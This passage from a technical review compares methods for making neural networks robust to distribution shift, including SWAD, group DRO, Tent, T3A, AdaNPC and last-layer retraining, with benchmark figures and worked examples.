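Suppose that 20 combinations of settings look equally good on source data, but their target accuracies vary with a standard deviation of two points. Choosing one with source data gives an average result. Choosing the best with target labels adds about 3.7 points, assuming a normal distribution, even if the training method doesn't improve robustness. Tuning a new method with target labels and its baseline with source data would make that difference look like an improvement from the method.

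Comparisons are unfair when only some methods have their settings chosen with target labels. Giving every method the same access removes this unfairness but can still change the ranking. On DomainBed's coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label varies by domain, IRM scored 51.8 and ERM 52.0 with settings chosen on source data. With settings chosen using target labels, IRM scored 70.2 and ERM 58.5. IRM apparently has settings that work well here, but nobody could have found them from the source data. Using target labels for IRM only would show a gain of 18 points over ERM.

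Scores chosen with target labels also no longer measure how well a method handles an unknown domain. If we have labelled target examples, we could train on them or, with a nearest-neighbour vote, store them. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle rule to 20 evaluations on the target data and advised researchers to say clearly when results were selected this way.

Teney and colleagues object that choosing models with source data discards those that trade some source accuracy for higher target accuracy, a problem illustrated by the detector that relied on rarity. The objection is sound, but even when models were chosen with target labels, the best method in DomainBed beat ERM by only half a point on average. Stopping training early might still have helped, since this oracle rule considered only networks at the end of training.

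### Averaging weights during training

Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD) produced a larger gain on five of the same datasets. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, train a network as usual but save its weights after every step, then average them:

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e} \theta_t$$

The averaging starts at step $t_s$, when the loss on held-out source examples first stops improving, and ends at $t_e$, when that loss has clearly begun to rise. The result is a single network of the usual size.

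| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Best earlier result | 86.6 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 65.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

SWAD improves on ERM for every dataset, by 3.6 points on average. The ERM baseline is reasonable, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 63.8 on these five datasets. SWAD's averaging step needs held-out source examples to choose when to start and stop, but no target data or domain labels. SWAD is therefore one of the best candidates for a method that helps when the architecture and data are fixed. However, all the SWAD scores come from its developers, not from an independent replication.

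Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flat minima, regions where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. Ordinary training often ends near the edge of such a region, and averaging moves the weights towards its centre. Their measurements on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, support this explanation.

Their theory is less convincing as an explanation of robustness. It bounds the target error by the sum of the worst source loss near the chosen weights, half the average divergence between source and target, and a term for sample size. A flatter minimum can reduce the first term but not the divergence. If the source and target images don't overlap at all, as is nearly true of photographs and sketches, half the divergence equals 1, so the bound is above 100% error and guarantees nothing.

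It is also unclear how much of the gain is effective robustness. Cha and colleagues argue that it doesn't come only from better accuracy on the source domains, because methods such as Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, improve source accuracy without improving accuracy on new domains. But they also report that methods designed to find flat minima improve both. Fitting a line to the source and new-domain accuracies of ordinary networks on each dataset would show how much of the 3.6-point gain remains after accounting for source accuracy.

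### Using group labels

ERM minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice, training gives more weight to groups with larger errors. This requires a group label for every training example.

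Suppose that 90% of the training data belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, and that training could produce either of two networks.

| Network | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Average error in training | Average error if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by ERM | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Preferred by group DRO | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 12.5% |

Group DRO loses two points of accuracy on the source but gains ten if the target contains equal numbers from each group. Its error can't exceed 15% on any mixture of the two groups if the distribution within each group stays the same. This is an advantage when the groups are known and only their proportions change. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work in which group DRO raised the accuracy of vision models on their worst group.

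The guarantee doesn't cover groups absent from training. DomainBed tests that case, using the training domains as groups. With settings chosen on source data, group DRO averaged 65.5 against ERM's 67.0. Most of the deficit came from DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7 against 41.2. Across the other six datasets, it averaged less than half a point behind. DomainBed therefore showed no general advantage for group DRO on new domains, but it didn't test changes in group proportions, for which the method is best suited.

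Group labels are extra information, so a fair baseline should be able to use them too. The simplest such baseline would be ERM with more weight on the smaller groups.

### Edited film reviews as a change of data

In a sentiment experiment, Schmaltz kept the architecture the same and changed only the training data. Crowd workers wrote the edited reviews used for training. Schmaltz tested the network on original reviews, crowd-edited reviews, reviews that researchers had edited in a similar way, and tweets. None of the researcher-edited reviews were used for training or tuning. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

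| Training reviews | Original | Crowd-edited | Researcher-edited | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| 1,700 originals with their edited versions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 64.2 |
| 1,700 edited, 1,700 unrelated originals | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 75.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 93.0 | 87.9 | 81.4 | 72.0 |
| 19,000 originals, 1,700 edited | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 66.9 |
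| 17,300 unrelated originals, 1,700 edited | 93.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 76.5 |

Replacing half of the 3,400 original reviews with edited ones raised accuracy on the researchers' edits from 82.4% to 93.0%. Accuracy on original reviews fell slightly, so better performance on the source can't explain the gain. Training on 19,000 original reviews instead of 3,400 didn't help, much as training on more ImageNet images left networks on the same line.

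Most of the gain doesn't depend on having both versions of a review. Schmaltz tested whether seeing a review beside its opposite teaches the network which words carry the sentiment. When the edited reviews were paired with unrelated originals instead, the network still reached 91.2%.

Alternatively, the network may have adapted to edited text. Schmaltz trained a separate classifier to tell original reviews from crowd-edited ones, and it was right 79.6% of the time, so the editing leaves detectable traces. Researchers' edits may leave similar traces, such as a negative phrase in a review that otherwise reads as praise. If so, the edited training reviews would partly serve as examples of the target domain.

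The results on tweets fit this second explanation better. If the network had learned which words matter for sentiment in general, its accuracy on tweets should have improved too. With 3,400 training reviews, the paired edits lowered that accuracy by 13.6 points. The unpaired edits lowered it by 2.7 points with the smaller training set and raised it by 4.5 with the larger one. With a smaller version of BERT, paired edits lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in one comparison and raised it by 4.1 in another. The large network never scored higher with edited reviews than the 77.8% from 3,400 original reviews.

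### Pretrained networks and overlap with the target

Pretraining complicates all these comparisons, because a domain missing from the labelled training data may have been common in the pretraining data. DomainBed's ResNet-50 networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. On PACS, ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were withheld, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the network had also already seen them in pretraining.

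Two training methods that start from the same pretrained weights can be compared fairly, but their scores don't measure how well either performs on a domain the network was never trained on.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining depends on how people use the pretrained network. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both source and target than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training were above that line, so training on the source data may remove some of the robustness that pretraining provides. On the wildlife photographs, however, pretrained networks were on a different line even after further training, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the cameras in the training data.

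Overlap is harder to rule out for CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, because its training data are much broader. Teney and colleagues cite work that attributes CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than their quantity. Such a network may have been trained on many cartoons and sketches before researchers withhold those styles from the labelled data.

The main comparisons of training methods date from 2020 and 2021 and mostly used networks that are small by current standards. They are good evidence that ERM is a strong baseline and that unequal tuning can create false gains, but they don't show how SWAD or group DRO would rank with the large pretrained networks of 2026. Stronger pretraining might leave less for a training method to improve, or it might provide useful features that ERM then fails to use. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) still call brittleness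 under distribution shift a significant barrier to using deep networks in practice, although their experiments don't compare training methods.

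## Changing the predictions of an already trained network

Many people use networks that someone else trained and can't afford to retrain them, but they can still change how a network gets from an input to an answer. The methods differ mainly in what they use besides the trained weights: nothing, unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, other weights, or new labelled examples.

### Using only the network and the input

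Temperature scaling divides the network's class scores $z_i$ by a constant $T$ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c/T)}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.84 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$. Dividing the scores by a positive number never changes which is highest, so temperature scaling can't change accuracy on any distribution. Its purpose is to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the network's accuracy. With two classes, it also keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so a selective predictor that answers the most confident 30% would answer the same inputs at any temperature.

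The temperature $\tau$ in Schmaltz's vote is different, because changing it can change the prediction.

Test-time augmentation can also change predictions. It runs the network on $M$ altered copies of an input, such as crops or mirror images, and averages the probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid a_m(x))$$

where $a_m$ is the $m$-th alteration. Suppose there are two classes and the right one gets 0.45 on the original photograph but 0.60 and 0.65 on two crops. The average is 0.57, so the answer changes from wrong to right. As with averaging over neighbours, this removes scattered mistakes but not systematic ones. A network that judges birds by their background will make the same mistake on every crop that includes the background.

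The method can also make predictions worse. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with four kinds of severe artificial blur. The network alone was wrong on 83.8% of images on average. With a method labelled "TTA", presumably test-time augmentation, it was wrong on 85.2%, and the error fell for only one kind of blur. MEMO, which briefly updates the network on each image so that it gives altered copies of that image the same confident answer, lowered the average error to 79.8%. Because the blur is artificial, these figures are weak evidence about natural shifts.

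### Tent and entropy minimisation

Tent, the test-time adaptation method of Wang and colleagues, uses unlabelled target inputs to make the network's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature inside the network:

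$$x' = g\,\frac{x - \mu}{\text{sd}} + b$$

Normally the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation sd come from the training data, and the scale $g$ and offset $b$ stay as training left them. When a batch of target inputs arrives, Tent takes four steps:

1. Compute a new mean and standard deviation for each feature from the batch itself.
2. Predict a class for every input in the batch.
3. Calculate the average entropy of these predictions and its gradient with respect to every $g$ and $b$.
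4. Change each $g$ and $b$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right, and because heavier corruption raised the entropy. But entropy doesn't depend on the true label. With two classes, a score $s$ and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the direction that lowers the entropy is

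$$-\frac{dH}{ds} = s\,p\,(1 - p)$$

This always has the same sign as $s$, so adapting to one input alone would only make its existing prediction more confident. Predictions can change because all the inputs in a batch share the same $g$ and $b$. The inputs with the most influence have a probability of about 0.82 for their predicted class, and they can move less certain inputs across the decision boundary.

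This is a problem if the moderately confident predictions are wrong. The invented grammar detector computes the score $x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is grammar and $x_2$ is rarity. Suppose that every word in a news batch is correct, half of the words are rare, and we adapt the two weights directly. A rare word has a score of 2 and a common one has a score of $-4$, so the formula gives rare words three times as much influence as common ones. The average step lowers the weight on grammar by 0.07 times the learning rate and raises the weight on rarity by 0.14 times the learning rate. Minimising entropy therefore makes the detector rely even more on rarity, the spurious feature.

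Tent works well on artificial corruptions. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the original network had an error of 40.8%. Recomputing the means and standard deviations reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent's updates reduced it further to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from recomputing. On corrupted ImageNet images, the error was 44.0% with Tent, 49.9% with recomputing alone, and 47.4% with the best robust training method that Wang and colleagues cite.

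Tent's results on digits depended on the direction of the shift. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. In the opposite direction, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Before adaptation, that network classified fewer than a third of the photographs correctly, so most of the predictions Tent reinforced were wrong. A method that trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together reached an error of 38.7%.

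### Adjusting class prototypes

Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, leave the representation alone and adjust only the last layer. That layer holds one vector of weights $\omega_k$ for each class and gives an input with representation $z$ the score $z \cdot \omega_k$. Each $\omega_k$ is a template for its class, but it comes from the source data. Their method, T3A, builds new templates from the target inputs:

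1. Predict the input's class with the original last layer.
2. Scale its representation to length 1 and add it to a list for the predicted class. Each list starts with the original template, also scaled to length 1.
3. Keep only the most confident predictions in each list, up to a fixed number.
4. Average each list to get a new template $c_k$, and predict the class with the highest $z \cdot c_k$.

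Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four of the datasets in DomainBed and chose all settings using source data. Average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.1%. It rose by 2.3 points on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and by 0.5 points on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. T3A also raised the average for each of ten pretrained networks by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the best of those networks gained 7.8 points.

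The original version of Tent needs normalisation layers, which DomainBed leaves out of its networks. A separate comparison therefore used a ResNet-50 that keeps them. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| Recomputed means and deviations | 71.3 | 85.8 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 66.5 |
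| Tent | 75.4 | 87.0 | 66.9 | 42.6 | 68.0 |
| SHOT | 61.6 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| T3A | 76.0 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 44.6 | 68.5 |

Tent and T3A gained less than one point on average, and every method made the wildlife results worse. SHOT, which updates everything before the last layer, lost more than 11 points on two datasets. It favours spreading predictions evenly over the classes, which probably does harm when some classes are much more common than others.

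When Iwasawa and Matsuo used labelled target examples to choose settings, Tent did about as well as T3A. T3A's advantage may therefore be that it has fewer settings to get wrong.

### A growing memory of neighbours

AdaNPC is closer to a vote approximation. Its memory starts with the representations and true labels of the training examples. To classify an input $x$, it finds the $k$ most similar stored examples and adds up their similarities for each class:

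$$v_c(x) = \sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \cos(z, z_j)\,\mathbb{1}[y_j = c]$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours, and $\mathbb{1}[y_j = c]$ is 1 if example $j$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. AdaNPC predicts the class with the largest sum. If the prediction is confident enough, it then stores the input with its predicted label, so later target inputs can have earlier ones as neighbours. Unlike Schmaltz's vote, AdaNPC's vote doesn't use the network's stored scores and isn't fitted to match the network.

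Across five DomainBed datasets, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72.7%, against 71.3% for ERM and 71.7% for the best of ten other training methods. In a smaller test on PACS, with networks from ordinary training, the gain depended on the number of neighbours. The last layer scored 84.2%, while the memory scored 84.3% or 84.4% with 50, 75 or 100 neighbours, 85.4% with 125 and 85.6% with 150. Zhang and colleagues apparently used target labels to choose the model in this test, so someone without those labels might get almost no gain.

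AdaNPC improved accuracy most when the shift was gradual. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits, then tested it on digits rotated by increasing angles, up to 75 degrees. At 75 degrees, AdaNPC's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher than the unadapted network's. Each group of images resembled the previous one, so most predicted labels were presumably right and could help classify the next group.

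A sudden shift provides no such chain. If the invented detector flagged a rare word in a news report and stored it as an error, that false label would be the nearest neighbour of the next such word, at distance zero. In a real example of misleading neighbours from Zhang and colleagues, the images nearest to a giraffe mostly showed people or dogs in similar poses. They suggest letting a person remove obviously wrong neighbours.

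### Collapse, tuning and batches

A network could minimise Tent's objective, entropy, by assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested whether methods drift towards such failures over time. Their benchmark, CCC, contains streams of 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet images in which one corruption gradually replaces another. That is ten times as long as CIN-C, an earlier benchmark that joins 15 corruptions end to end.

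Press and colleagues consider a method to have collapsed when its accuracy falls below the unadapted network's. Their baseline, RDumb, minimises entropy on selected inputs and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
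| Recomputed means and deviations | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA was designed for long use and restores a few weights at every step. It looked successful on the shorter benchmark but still collapsed on CCC. EATA, which skips uncertain or repetitive predictions and penalises large changes to the weights, avoided collapse with the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, however, it was less accurate on the medium stream than no adaptation (38.5% compared with 42.0%). Recomputing the means and deviations didn't cause collapse, because it starts afresh with every batch and can't accumulate mistakes.

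RDumb's success suggests that short periods of adaptation are useful and that the problem comes from letting the changes build up. Press and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, but *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same long-run problem on ImageNet-R and DomainNet. It also reports the problem in newer methods that use a mean teacher, a second copy of the network that changes more slowly and supplies labels for the first. RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and the best interval between resets probably varies. The paper's own method performed about as well without an interval to tune.

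Tuning is difficult across the field because the target data has no labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and that simple methods could match sophisticated ones when well tuned. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing settings without test labels. Only a method that resets the network at every step was robust to how the settings were chosen. The selection rules that worked consistently needed extra information, either a few labelled target examples or the pretraining data.

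Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* that tuning is hard because each update depends on the batches before it, so a poor setting can do more damage as the stream continues. They compared ten methods on several kinds of shift, including natural shifts, label shift and changes in a spurious correlation. Results varied greatly with the network being adapted, and no method handled every kind of shift even with the best settings.

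Batch size can also affect accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues cut the batch from 32 images to 2, the accuracy of training the whole network on its own confident predictions fell from 77.2% to 58.6% on VLCS. The unadapted network scored 77.8%. T3A and AdaNPC gave the same results on VLCS with either batch size.

Large batches don't solve the problem if their mix of classes is unusual. Suppose a feature averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and a batch contains only cats. Normalizing with the recomputed mean subtracts 1 from every value, which removes the evidence that the animals are cats. A camera that photographs the same herd all afternoon could produce batches with only one class.

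There is less evidence for text. *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports strong improvements in question answering, but also notes that updating large language models takes a lot of compute and that settings are hard to choose before the test data arrive. Even on corrupted CIFAR-10, researchers are still studying whether adaptation helps. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares Tent, EATA, recomputed normalisation and the fixed network on the same batches, condition by condition. Including the fixed network is essential because a new method can easily beat Tent after Tent has collapsed.

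### Ensembles and interpolated weights

An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained networks. If network $m$ predicts $f_m$, the average prediction is $\bar{f}$ and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar{f})^2$$

The ensemble's squared error is the networks' average squared error minus a term that measures how much they disagree. Suppose the true value is 1 and two networks predict 0.2 and 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.34, but the ensemble predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. If both networks had predicted 0.2, averaging would not have reduced the error. Networks trained on the same essays could well all rely on rare words, and then an ensemble would keep the false alarms.

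Even if an ensemble includes the original network, its other members add separately trained weights, so the ensemble doesn't hold the trained weights fixed. The other members also multiply the computation required. If an ensemble outperforms one of its members, that is therefore no evidence that the original network could have been used better.

Interpolation combines two networks without that extra cost in use. Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, start with a zero-shot model, a pretrained network that can classify images without training on the task's own labels. They fine-tune it on labelled data for the task, then average the weights from before and after:

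$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. The zero-shot model does well under distribution shift, while ordinary fine-tuning gives high accuracy on the source. Wortsman and colleagues report that the average is more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned model and keeps its high source accuracy.

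Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks can fail completely. For example, a network that computes $w_1 w_2 x$ gives the same output with weights $(1, 2)$ as with $(-1, -2)$, but the average of these weights is $(0, 0)$, which gives zero for every input. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

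The interpolated network is again a different model. Compared with the fine-tuned network, it restores some of what pretraining on much broader data had provided, and compared with the pretrained network, it adds what fine-tuning learned from labelled examples. Choosing $\alpha$ with target labels would add more information.

### Retraining the last layer

A small amount of the right labelled data can have a large effect. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies networks trained on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the kind of bird. The other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

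They varied this link between bird and background and trained a ResNet-50 each time. They tested the networks on images with normal backgrounds and on similar images with a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training images | Normal backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
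| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognise about 94% of birds when the background was removed. It had learned what the birds look like, but its final decision relied too much on the background. Spurious features don't explain every mistake. The network trained on grey backgrounds couldn't have learned a false link between birds and backgrounds, but it still scored only 75.2% on normal images, presumably because it had never learned to ignore a background.

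Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, freezes everything except the last layer and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small labelled set in which every group is equally common. Held-out examples worked much better than reused training examples. The method matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard tests of spurious correlations, and on ImageNet networks it reduced reliance on background and texture after a few minutes of training. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the balanced set as a requirement, so the method, like group DRO, can be used only when the relevant groups are known.

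The useful features also have to reach the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got none of the worst group right. A new classifier on the same features could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the new classifier did well on all three kinds of picture. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that selecting features from all the layers gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks, which suggests that networks sometimes discard important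 features before the last layer.

Similar gains are possible on new domains. Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained only the last layer on labelled target data and raised average accuracy on VLCS from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% they got by retraining the whole network. T3A, which adjusts the same layer without labels, gained only two or three points on that dataset. The representation therefore supported a much better decision rule than T3A could find from unlabelled inputs.

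The same is true of the invented grammar detector, whose representation $(x_1, 3x_2)$ still contains the grammatical feature. With balanced examples of all four combinations, a new last layer would learn to use only $x_1$. A correct rare word would then get a negative score instead of 2, so it would no longer cause a false alarm.

A vote fitted to copy the network on essays gets no such information, and none of its three fitted numbers can make grammar count for more than rarity in the distance. But a vote could learn a better distance from the same balanced examples. If that distance ignored the second number, rarity, the stored correct words would be at distance 0 from the rare word and the stored errors at distance 2. With the earlier settings and the same stored examples, the vote would change from 1.45 to $-1.14$, which is the right answer, but the improvement would come from the new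 labelled data rather than from voting.

The following table compares the methods by what they add to the trained network. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | What it adds | Typical gain | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One constant | None | Can't correct any prediction |
| Test-time augmentation | Altered copies of the input | Uncertain; a loss of 1.4 on severe blur | Repeats systematic mistakes |
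| Recomputed normalisation | A batch of unlabelled target inputs | 23.5 on corrupted CIFAR-10; a loss of 1.3 on four natural shifts | Batches with an unusual mix of classes |
| Tent | The same, plus updates to under 1% of the weights | 5.9 more than recomputing on corrupted ImageNet; 0.2 over no adaptation on the natural shifts | Collapses on long streams; reinforces wrong predictions |
| T3A | Unlabelled target inputs | 0.6 to 2.2 on natural shifts | Slight loss on wildlife photographs with some networks |
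| AdaNPC | Stored training examples and unlabelled target inputs | 1.4 on five DomainBed datasets | Can store its own mistakes; depends on the number of neighbours |
| Ensemble | Other trained networks | Depends on how much they disagree | Mistakes that all members share |
| Weight interpolation | A second set of weights | Better under shift than fine-tuning alone | Networks whose weights can't be averaged |
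| Last-layer retraining | Labelled examples, balanced or from the target | 10.4 on VLCS with target labels | Useful features missing from the last layer |
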